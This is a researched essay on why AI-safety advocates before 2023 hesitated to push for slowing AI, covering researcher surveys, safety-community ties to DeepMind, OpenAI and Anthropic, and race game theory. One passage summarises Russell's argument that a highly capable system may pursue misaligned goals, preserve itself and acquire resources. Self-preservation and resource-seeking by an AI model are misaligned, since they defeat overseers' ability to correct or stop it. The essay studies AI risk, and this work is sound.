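Many researchers seem to have cared about safety for the reason Russell and Tegmark gave. In June 2016 the White House's science office and Carnegie Mellon University held a conference on AI safety. According to detailed notes posted by one attendee, the researchers and officials there wanted to prevent accidents partly because accidents would frighten the public and dry up funding. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon, who said he was presenting the consensus of the university's computer scientists, warned that accidents could lead to a freeze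 on AI research. An official from the National Security Council compared AI to genetically modified crops, which public opposition had largely kept out of Europe.

According to the same notes, one person asked John Launchbury of DARPA, the US military's research agency, whether countries in an AI arms race should go "slow and secure" or "fast and risky". The audience laughed, and Launchbury answered "fast and secure". The audience was also amused when another speaker mentioned superintelligence.

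One attendee's conference notes are the best evidence from the time that advocating a slowdown would have alienated machine learning researchers. For the researchers they describe, one purpose of safety work was to avoid a slowdown, so campaigners for a slowdown would have been asking them to accept the outcome they were trying to prevent. Still, the notes are one person's account of one conference, and the attendee had talked with only about a dozen people who worked outside organisations concerned with existential risk.

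Researchers could disagree about the danger and stay on good terms. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the risk comes from deploying a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, because the results may be unpredictable and irreversible. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who was sceptical of such warnings, published a response that opened courteously. But Dafoe and Russell had only asked readers to support work on the problem, and had not asked Etzioni to stop his own work.

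### Limits that researchers accepted

OpenAI tried a mild form of restraint in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a system that generated text, but released only a smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one for "malicious purposes". It released the full model eight months later. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach as an innovation in publishing that led to controversy.

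A survey of machine learning researchers offers some evidence of how much damage the GPT-2 controversy did. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, researchers rated how far they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. OpenAI was among the more trusted technology companies, along with DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. Of the researchers surveyed, 59% agreed that institutions should review machine learning research for possible harms before publishing it, and only 22% thought that researchers must always share a trained model.

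So OpenAI could hold back a model for months and keep a relatively good reputation among researchers. However, this was a small test of the alienation argument, because OpenAI was temporarily restricting its own product and nobody else had to stop doing anything.

Military AI is a better test, because researchers supported stopping whole projects in that field. In the same survey by Zhang and colleagues, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took up such work. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Of the researchers surveyed, 59% supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

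Machine learning researchers therefore didn't treat every call to halt AI work as an attack on their field. They were willing to give up a narrow application they found morally objectionable, and some had organised the campaign themselves. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to halt one category of AI work, but it is weaker evidence of how researchers would respond to a halt on general-purpose models, which many found exciting and hoped would do a great deal of good.

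### What researchers thought about safety

Three surveys asked machine learning researchers whether AI safety should be a higher priority. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first, conducted in the same year as the EA Forum thread. Zhang and colleagues conducted the second. The third, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), repeated almost all of the first survey's questions with a new sample. All three surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS (earlier called NIPS) or ICML, the field's leading conferences.

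| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Response rate | Wanted more priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |

The 2019 figure is hard to compare with the others because Zhang and colleagues defined safety more broadly, to include making AI systems more robust and trustworthy. The 2016 and 2022 surveys used the same definition. AI Impacts puts the 2016 total at 49%, and by its count the share who wanted safety research to have "much more" priority rose from 14% to 33% between those two surveys.

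Both surveys also showed respondents a short argument by Russell that a highly capable system may have goals that don't match human values, and will try to preserve itself and acquire resources to achieve them. In 2016, 39% thought the argument pointed to a problem of more than moderate importance, and by 2022 the figure was 58%. Over the same period, the share who thought working on the problem at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI fell from 63% to 40%.

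The 2016 results fit the thread's description of researchers as indifferent or mildly friendly. Only 12% wanted society to give safety research less priority, but most did not yet consider Russell's problem worth much effort. By 2022 the safety community had many more sympathisers in machine learning, so it had more goodwill to lose, but it could also expect more researchers to listen to an argument for caution.

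Most researchers did not answer these surveys, and those who did may have been unrepresentative. In 2016, respondents averaged fewer citations than a sample of non-respondents (about 2,740 against 4,530) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Grace and colleagues considered these differences small, but the most senior researchers have the most say over hiring and funding, so their hostility would have done the most damage. Commenters on *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) discussed whether the logo of MIRI, a group known for its worries about AI, had affected who took part in that survey. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had worked on the analysis, thought there was no good way to find out.

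A larger problem is that none of these questions was about slowing AI down. Someone can want more safety research and still want capabilities research to continue at full speed, as the friendlier researchers described in the thread did. The surveys also measured opinion when there was no prominent campaign for a slowdown, whereas the alienation argument is a prediction about how opinion would change in response to one.

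Even the growth in support for safety has two plausible explanations, and the surveys can't distinguish between them. Researchers may have become more supportive because safety advocates were patient and did not threaten their work, which would mean the quiet approach succeeded. Or they may have become more worried because AI systems were improving quickly, in which case they might also have tolerated a call for restraint. A proper test wasn't possible until the question of restraint became public in 2023.

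### Was it a betrayal?

By 2022 the fear of alienating researchers had become partly moral. Grace reports an argument, which Scott Alexander had summarised, that agitating for slower AI meant "defecting" against capabilities researchers who were good friends of the safety community. In game theory, to defect is to stop cooperating for one's own advantage.

Grace accepted that the people in control of AI capabilities might respond badly to a push for slower progress. But she thought this worry should be described as "we might get punished", which is a prediction about how other people will act, rather than "we shouldn't defect", which implies that asking for caution is wrong. She thought AI researchers had no moral right to endanger the world, so insisting that they move more carefully would not wrong them. She also objected to calling it cooperation when safety people were afraid to represent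 their own interests while capabilities researchers built dangerous AI.

She worried that talk of defection could itself cause hostility. If a man calls every evening with his friends "cheating on my partner", his partner may reasonably feel hurt, even though seeing friends is fine. Similarly, researchers might take a request for caution as a betrayal if the people making it seemed to see it that way.

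This is a good answer to anybody who kept quiet out of loyalty, but a much weaker one to the participants in the 2016 thread, who mostly argued from consequences. If researchers withdrew their support from safety work, the loss would be just as large whether or not they were justified.

Grace also argued that many researchers, perhaps most, would think caution was in their own interest, because they did not want to destroy the world and many agreed that AI might do so. She suggested helping researchers who thought their work could kill everyone to organise and stop doing it together. The 2022 survey gives her argument some support, since 48% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

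But researchers can think that AI might cause extinction without wanting to slow it down. The median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in both 2016 and 2022, and 2016 was the year the conference audience laughed at the question about going slowly. The growing support for safety research is better evidence for Grace's view than the extinction estimates are.

Finally, Grace questioned why the safety community had to do the campaigning. Even if machine learning researchers would regard a campaign by their friends as a betrayal, the same campaign by people outside the safety community would not be one. Many outsiders also had a stake in whether AI killed everyone, and some of them could argue for slowing it down while safety researchers kept their alliances.

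This is Grace's best reply, because it could prevent the alienation instead of merely disputing how severe it would be. It works only if AI researchers can tell the two groups apart, and ITIF had not been careful about such distinctions when it gave its award to a "loose coalition of scientists and luminaries". Outsiders would also have needed somebody to explain the danger to them, and safety researchers were the obvious people to do it. Grace did not expect that to be very difficult, because she had often discussed AI risk with Uber drivers and other strangers and could not remember having any trouble.

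## Why did people expect to lose influence at the AI labs?

People who worried about AI risk had helped to found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which built many of the most capable AI systems of the period. By 2022 members of the safety community worked at all three companies, and one had sat on OpenAI's board for several years. A campaign to slow AI down would have risked not only the goodwill of machine learning researchers in general but also these positions.

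### Founders and early investors

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, and his co-founder Demis Hassabis looked for money among people who took the idea seriously. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit, a conference funded by the investor Peter Thiel, so that he could have a minute with Thiel. Jaan Tallinn invested too, and *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* describes him as a former director of the company. In a comment under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, an investor who is evidently Tallinn wrote that his fund had joined the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

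Tallinn invested in AI companies because he thought AI was dangerous. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he says he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", although by then he thought the plan had failed. A worried investor who replaces an indifferent one gets a chance to be heard without speeding up the company's work, but if the company would otherwise have struggled to raise the money, he helps it build the technology he fears.

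OpenAI began with Sam Altman's judgment, in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that, in that case, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A month later Altman proposed five people to govern the technology, including Dustin Moskovitz, and suggested holding back a planned letter on regulation until the new lab was under way. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

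AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reports that Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its former vice-president of safety and policy, left with at least nine colleagues to found Anthropic. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, more than four times its first round. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major donor to effective altruism, led the round, and Tallinn invested again.

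### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance work. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support instead because it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. Open Philanthropy received no equity.

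The grant was very large for the field. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records $3.75 million for MIRI that October, an eighth as much, also over three years. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Nobody could plan in detail for a situation ten years away, so it seemed better to be close to the people who would make the decisions. Open Philanthropy also hoped that the partnership would make safety research more respectable and improve the careers of people who entered it.

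Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He expected to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research, but did not list slower AI progress as a goal.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI gained more from the deal than Open Philanthropy did. He calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, but considered it nominal for OpenAI. He inferred that OpenAI must have wanted something other than money, namely endorsement as a safety venture. The grant did look small beside the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI had announced, but OpenAI received much less than that. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), the non-profit received under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million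 from other donors. If the second figure includes Open Philanthropy's money, the grant made up a little over a fifth of the total. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to want the money, though it may well have valued the endorsement too.

Open Philanthropy's money did not give it much leverage over OpenAI for long. OpenAI (2024) says the company realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars of computing power. That July, Ilya Sutskever wanted to expand its cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $18 million over the next year. Open Philanthropy was giving $10 million a year. OpenAI set up a for-profit company in March 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and a total of $13 billion by 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

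Karnofsky still had a vote, but *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* (Loeber) reproduces a 2020 filing that lists him as one of eight directors. He resigned in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined the board on 8 September. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2021), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman praised her thinking about the long-term risks of AI. Whether Karnofsky had picked her as his successor is speculation.

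### What a quarrel might have cost

Grace summarised Alexander as arguing that friendship with capabilities researchers was valuable partly because it ensured that labs took safety seriously. DeepMind and OpenAI also had two of the largest safety teams anywhere, paid these researchers well and let them work on the newest models. A safety researcher who left could find another paid job, but could not easily get access to a model like GPT-3 elsewhere. Losing that access was probably the most serious loss for anyone who believed that the most useful safety research needs the most advanced systems.

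People also hoped to agree on rules with the companies. In 2022 one team was trying to get them to adopt a common policy on publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were at least listening. Others thought that friendly companies might help draft regulation, or that Hassabis might be persuaded to carry out the pause he had talked about.

The most ambitious hope was that lab employees would stop a dangerous system as it emerged. One supporter of outreach to the labs imagined an ordinary OpenAI employee noticing, in the middle of a training run, that a system is quickly becoming far more intelligent than people. The employee stops the run and takes the graph to management. OpenAI warns DeepMind, and both companies stop scaling up and work on alignment instead. This could work only if the employee already understood the danger and managers trusted the employee's judgment. Someone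 who believed in this scenario would understandably not want OpenAI's management to associate AI safety with a hostile campaign.

But the companies had their own reasons to keep their safety teams. The teams attracted talented recruits and made models more reliable, and a company that dismissed them to punish outside critics would have looked reckless. It seems more likely that a quarrel would have ended informal benefits, such as invitations, candid conversations and early news of what the labs were building. Losing these would have mattered, but less than the end of safety research at the labs.

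### Whether it matters who is in the room

Grace was particularly sceptical about the value of being inside the labs. She reasoned that if the usual argument for AI risk is right, the feelings of the people who switch on a superhuman system make very little difference. She suspected that people generally overrate having someone with their own values do a job. But she acknowledged that the world is messier than this, and wrote that she would "pay a lot to be in the room to try".

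Her argument is strong against an insider who can only hope to run the project with better intentions, but much weaker against one who can stop a launch or get the company to use a safety method it would otherwise have skipped. The value of a position inside a lab therefore depends on how often the person in it can say no and be obeyed, which board members can do sometimes and researchers seldom can.

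In a discussion of whether to talk to ordinary lab employees, one participant argued that as organisations grow, incentives come to matter more than what individual staff want. If a team publishes a set of safety tests that every model must pass before release, other employees will tend to build models that pass the tests, because that earns them praise and promotion, even if each of them is somewhat worried about extinction. He thought it far more useful to work out which few people make which decisions, and talk to them.

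Influence can also be harmful if paying for it speeds up the company. A critic of the OpenAI grant compared ambitious AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. With the $105 million or so that OpenAI had from other donors, the chance of at least one breakthrough would be

1 − 0.99^105 ≈ 65%.

Adding Open Philanthropy's $30 million raises the probability to 1 − 0.99^135 ≈ 74%. The odds are invented, but they show that a grant can matter to a company that also has other donors. A defender of the grant replied that without it, OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and started its next round of fundraising earlier. The defender also hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had, if anything, slowed OpenAI down. Microsoft's $1 billion investment two years later makes it plausible that OpenAI could have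 raised the money elsewhere. But it doesn't show how Open Philanthropy's endorsement affected OpenAI's recruitment, which was closer to Hoffman's objection.

### Ties and motives

Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI were personal as well as financial. It disclosed in 2017 that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, advised it on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. It also let OpenAI's staff review its account of the grant before publishing it.

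It is much harder to show that anyone kept quiet about slowing AI because of such ties. Lab salaries were high, and an employee who campaigned against the lab's main project might lose theirs. But the early OpenAI staff were not there for the highest pay available. Brockman told Musk in February 2016 that the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus some stock, and that Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million.

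Having a financial stake in the labs also did not reliably predict who stayed silent. Yudkowsky dismissed a public campaign in 2021 although he led no lab and thought the labs were likely to kill everyone. Tallinn, who had invested in two of the labs, was among the people Grace thanked in her essay. These two cases cannot rule out a general tendency for people with shares to stay quiet.

Friendship is a more plausible influence than money. Grace lists several less admirable motives that had come up in conversation or she thought were at work. One is discomfort with considering projects that bring you into conflict with other people. Slowing AI feels like getting in the way of someone else's work, so it seems to need a stronger justification than a project of your own. Financial interest is not on her list, though people rarely volunteer that they are protecting an investment. Close ties can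 also affect judgment without anyone hiding an opinion, because it is natural to believe a housemate who says his company will be careful.

### What the influence had achieved by the end of 2022

The best evidence in favor of working inside the labs is the research done there. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The safety papers Anthropic listed as its team's work in 2021 include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and work on learning from human preferences. By April 2022 Anthropic had partly reverse-engineered small language models and released a dataset that other labs could use to train models to better match what people want. Outsiders would have found much of this difficult.

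Some of the safety research also made AI more useful and therefore more profitable. OpenAI used a form of learning from human preferences to train ChatGPT, which turned an awkward text generator into a product that millions of people wanted. A system that follows instructions is safer in some ways than one that ignores them, so the commercial benefit does not make the research a mistake. But it means that the number of safety papers overstates how much the safety teams did to put safety ahead of capabilities.

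OpenAI moved toward publishing less openly, as the community wanted. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Alexander's essay against sharing AI research openly to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever replied within the hour that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still right for now because it helped with recruitment. By the time Open Philanthropy made its grant, it could cite OpenAI's statement that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. OpenAI later published its Charter and released GPT-2 in stages.

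It is hard to know how much credit outsiders deserve for this. As early as June 2015, Altman expected a continuing discussion about what to share, and OpenAI changed its public position before Karnofsky joined the board. Secrecy also benefits a company with competitors. The change was incomplete. Around the end of 2022, the supporter of outreach who imagined the halted training run still said the main thing he wanted was for the labs to stop publishing capabilities research.

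The departures from OpenAI are the strongest evidence against the idea that people could influence a lab from inside. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a press report, which cited two people familiar with the split and said it followed disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment. In 2022 Daniela Amodei gave a milder explanation, saying the group had wanted to work together on a focused research bet. Whatever the reason, within about a year OpenAI lost two vice-presidents concerned about safety, the head of its alignment research and the director whom Open Philanthropy had placed on its board. If these people could not steer the company, or thought they would do better elsewhere, a sympathetic junior researcher had little chance. Their departure also produced a third company training large models, although its leaders took the risks more seriously than most.

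There is no well-documented case before 2023 of someone from the community using a position at one of these labs to halt the training of a leading model. There may have been quieter successes. According to one second-hand account, an Open Philanthropy staff member said the board seat had led to good changes at OpenAI, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them. People deciding in 2022 whether to stay quiet to keep this influence had to take much of its value on trust.

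## Does the logic of a race show that slowing first is a mistake?

Someone with no friends or money in the leading labs could still think that a campaign to slow them down would do harm. In a race, each developer may neglect safety because it fears a rival will finish first. If only the careful developers slow down, the careless ones take the lead. This is the unilateral disarmament argument, which comes first in Grace's summary of the case against slowing AI.

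### Careful companies and careless ones

In his 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagined a campaign to shame AI companies, modelled on climate activism. He thought it would mostly hurt DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, "the companies most capable of feeling shame". If their leaders relented or their employees quit, the lead would pass to companies just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, which cared less about safety. He asked whether people would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044, or from China in 2048. He expected OpenAI to use whatever half-baked alignment methods existed by then, even if doing so took extra time and money. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible".

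Alexander acknowledged that he had made up the dates. He added that the real choice might be between 2030 and 2060, and that thirty extra years might improve alignment so much that even sceptics would pay attention.

If 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, as in Nick Beckstead's illustration, a four-year delay would cut it by about 13%. The delay would then do harm if Facebook were more than about 1.15 times as likely as OpenAI to cause a catastrophe with the same knowledge. A 30-year delay would cut the risk by about 65%, and Facebook could be nearly three times as dangerous before the delay did harm.

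The argument also applies only to measures that some developers can ignore. A law that binds both Facebook and OpenAI does not give Facebook the lead. Alexander thought rules allowing only three big companies to research AGI, very slowly and carefully, might please both the safety community and the companies. National laws still leave competitors abroad, which is why he called China the biggest problem.

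He also said that the founding of OpenAI had probably started a race with DeepMind. Wanting a careful developer to win can be a reason to start another company, which adds a competitor.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how extra competitors affect the risk of disaster. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

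A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* stands for enmity. At 0, teams don't care who succeeds, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper then looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each team chooses

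*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or total safety if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with *µ*, which measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners.

With *µ* = 1, the difference between the most and least capable possible teams counts for as much as the difference between total safety and none. The paper's formulas then give these probabilities of disaster:

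| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. More teams generally raise the risk here, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats many others. With *µ* = 6 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

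Later work partly revised the result about information. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), states that learn about each other may compete less if they find they are far apart, or drastically reduce safety if they find they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. This is encouraging for a slowdown, since rivals would struggle to agree to hold back if they couldn't see what the others were doing.

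Armstrong and colleagues explained why a race is dangerous, and they suggested building trust, merging projects and agreeing to move away from the equilibrium rather than running faster. They did not consider a team that publicly slows down first, but we can work out what would happen from the rules of their model.

Take two teams with enmity of 1, *µ* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities. Both choose *s* = 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster, and each team succeeds a quarter of the time. Now suppose one team commits to total safety:

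- If the rival does not notice, the cautious team wins only one time in eight. But the risk of disaster still falls, to 44%, because nothing goes wrong when the cautious team wins.
- If the rival notices and responds in its own interest, it can afford more caution too. Its best choice is *s* = √(2/3), or about 0.82. The risk falls to 12%, and the cautious team now succeeds a third of the time, which is more than before.

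In this case, slowing first is good for everyone, provided the rival can see it. But it is no longer in the team's own interest if cutting corners matters much more than skill. With *µ* = 0.2, a team that commits to total safety reduces the risk from 90% to about 15%, but its own chance of winning falls from 50% to about 3%.

The calculation also assumes that the rival believes in the danger, whereas Alexander was worried about companies that don't. If the rival took no precautions, then with *µ* = 1 a totally safe team could never win and disaster would be certain. But racing would hardly help, because the team's best choice, *s* = 1/3, would avoid disaster only about 7% of the time.

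### Games in which nobody has to build

In that model somebody always builds the AI. Grace's 2022 essay uses simpler games in which both sides can decline. A side loses 1 unit by building. A side that builds alone takes everything the other side has, which is worth 10. If anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that everything is destroyed and each side loses 10.

If *p* = 0, this is an ordinary arms race. A side that builds alone gains 9, and a side whose rival builds loses 1 if it builds too and 10 if it abstains. Each side is therefore better off building, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *p* = 1, building is suicide, so a rival's willingness to build is no reason to do the same.

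Grace's middle case has *p* = 0.5. The payoffs to one side are:

| | The other side builds | The other side abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Abstain | −10 | 0 |

A side that builds alone loses 1 by building and has an even chance of gaining or losing another 10, which averages −1. If both build, neither can take anything from the other, so each loses 1 and has an even chance of losing another 10, which averages −6. A side that abstains while the other builds loses its 10 either way, by conquest or by extinction. Each side therefore does best by doing whatever the other does.

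Grace did not work out where one kind of game turns into another, but it follows from her rules. Building alone is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1 = 9 − 20*p*,

and mutual restraint is worth 0, so building alone is better only if *p* is below 0.45. If the other side is already building, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* and abstaining is worth −10, so joining in is better only if *p* is below 0.9. Below 45%, then, the game is an arms race. Between 45% and 90% each side should match the other, and above 90% nobody should build whatever the other side does.

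By these numbers, the median machine learning researcher in the surveys, who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, would be in an arms race, but someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would not. Grace warned that all the parameters were made up. The cost of extinction matters especially, and her game sets it equal to the cost of defeat. If extinction costs 100 and defeat still costs 10, building alone is worth 9 − 110*p*, and the first threshold falls from 45% to about 8%.

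*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post that credits Grace, generalises this point. Mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of doom reaches 10% if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, or 1% if it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that a leader who hopes AI will help them escape ageing might value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar result at the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*. A country that does not accelerate against one that does wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's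 dilemma only if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

For example, if the slower country still wins 30% of the time, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Accelerating is then worthwhile only if a fifth of the difference in value between finishing first and second outweighs the shared harm. If the harm is larger, restraint by both countries is stable, but so is acceleration by both.

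### How much trust restraint requires

When both outcomes are stable, a side has to guess what the other will do. In Grace's game with *p* = 0.5, abstaining gains 1 unit if the other side abstains and loses 4 if it builds. If *q* is the probability that the other side will abstain, restraint pays only if

*q* > 4(1 − *q*),

which means *q* must be above 80%. Few people would have been so confident about a rival company, let alone a rival government. A person could therefore accept Grace's game, put the chance of doom at 50%, and still reasonably refuse to go first.

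The required confidence falls quickly as the loss assigned to extinction grows. With a loss of 100, abstaining gains 46 if the other side abstains and loses 4 if the other side builds, so *q* needs to be only 8%. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) made this argument about the United States and China. It called their situation a trust dilemma, because each state prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. It concluded that methods for checking treaty compliance could be far from perfect and still suffice, since the difference between cooperating and racing was so large.

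### If the other side is already building

The 90% threshold for answering a rival does not depend on how bad extinction is. If extinction has a value of −*D*, joining in is worth −1 − *Dp* and abstaining is worth −*Dp* − 10(1 − *p*). Both include −*Dp*, so the size of *D* doesn't affect which is larger.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, found the same "cancellation effect" in a more elaborate model of two players deciding when to deploy AGI. He argued that once a rival is racing, a player who waits will be either dominated by a successful rival or ruined by an unsuccessful one. A larger catastrophe therefore deters neither player. This is the best case for the unilateral disarmament argument, because it applies even to people who are very afraid of AI.

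But the terms cancel only if one side's decision does not change the chance of catastrophe. Suppose extinction is a loss of 100 units and a single project has a 30% chance of causing it. Joining in prevents a loss of 10 units in the 70% of cases where everyone survives, which is worth 7 units on average, but it uses up 1 unit. The net gain of 6 units equals the expected loss from a 6% chance of extinction. If a second project adds more than 6 percentage points of risk, abstaining is better, even though the rival carries on.

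A second project can add risk because it is another chance for something to go wrong and may make the first team hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Supporters of racing treat the rival's behaviour as fixed, but it may partly be a response to their own side's behaviour.

A cautious developer may also still win. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assumed that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that a country that pauses to maximise safety keeps some chance of reaching it first. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, their formulas imply that each should pause if the other does, once losing control is about 0.76 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Each should pause even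 if the other does not, once losing control is about 2.2 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

That threshold is low if losing control could mean extinction. However, two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, and the model's definition of "pause" is loose. In this example, the pausing country still wins about 32% of the time against a rival that races, which it could not do if it had really stopped work. The result therefore supports proceeding slowly and carefully more than it supports stopping altogether.

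The size of the lead also matters. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind will wait to deploy a risky technology until it has caught up, provided it is weak or the rivalry is only moderately hostile. A company could then use part of a two-year lead to work on safety, though it might lose a two-month lead by doing so. Alexander also thought it best for one team to have a clear lead, so that it could study safety at its own pace. His argument is therefore strongest against a slowdown long enough to use up the lead but too short to improve alignment much.

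### When a 7% risk favours caution

Grace also built a spreadsheet in which players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. She used it for an example that sounds like a clear case for racing, because AI is fairly safe and the opponent is worse than you. She assumed that:

- Unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future.
- A mediocre future is worth 5% as much as utopia if it is good and −5% if it is bad. You would always choose a good one, while your opponent has a 5% chance of choosing a bad one.
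- If AGI is aligned, you achieve the best outcome for certain, but your opponent has a 5% chance of ending up with a bad mediocre one.
- Moving from no safety work to full safety work reduces your chance of being first from 50% to zero.
- Your opponent puts everything into capabilities and nothing into safety.
- Your safety work is half as useful to your opponent as it is to you.

In her model, your best choice is still to put everything into safety. You are then certain to lose, but your opponent gets halfway to full safety.

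A rough calculation shows why. It counts utopia as 1 and doom as 0, treats halfway to safety as a 50% chance that the AI is aligned, and assumes that unaligned AI turns out well in 86% of cases. If nobody works on safety, the expected value is about 0.86 whoever wins. If you put everything into safety, your opponent wins, and the expected value is about 0.91. You gain by giving up the race because your opponent's victory is nearly as good as yours, and your research makes their AI safer.

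The result depends heavily on the assumption about the opponent. If an opponent's victory were worth only half as much as your own, the same calculation would favour racing, by about 0.65 to 0.47. Grace reported that friends had raised this objection, arguing that the other side might lock in foolish values and might not use anyone else's safety research. She doubted that foreign values were much worse, since any humans with vast intelligence at their disposal could probably create something close to utopia. People can reasonably disagree about the rival's values, and more game theory won't settle that disagreement.

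### What the models leave out

Grace thought her models "probably aren't very good" but were better than the intuitive ones that supported racing. Most of these games have two players who choose once, at the same moment, and know the payoffs. Real companies and governments watch each other for years, talk, change leaders and disagree internally. Abraham and colleagues found that repeated decisions can make cooperation easier, because a player can punish a rival that breaks a promise, but only if it can detect the breach. They list among the omissions the possibility that fast development causes minor accidents and a public backlash, which would shrink the advantage of being first.

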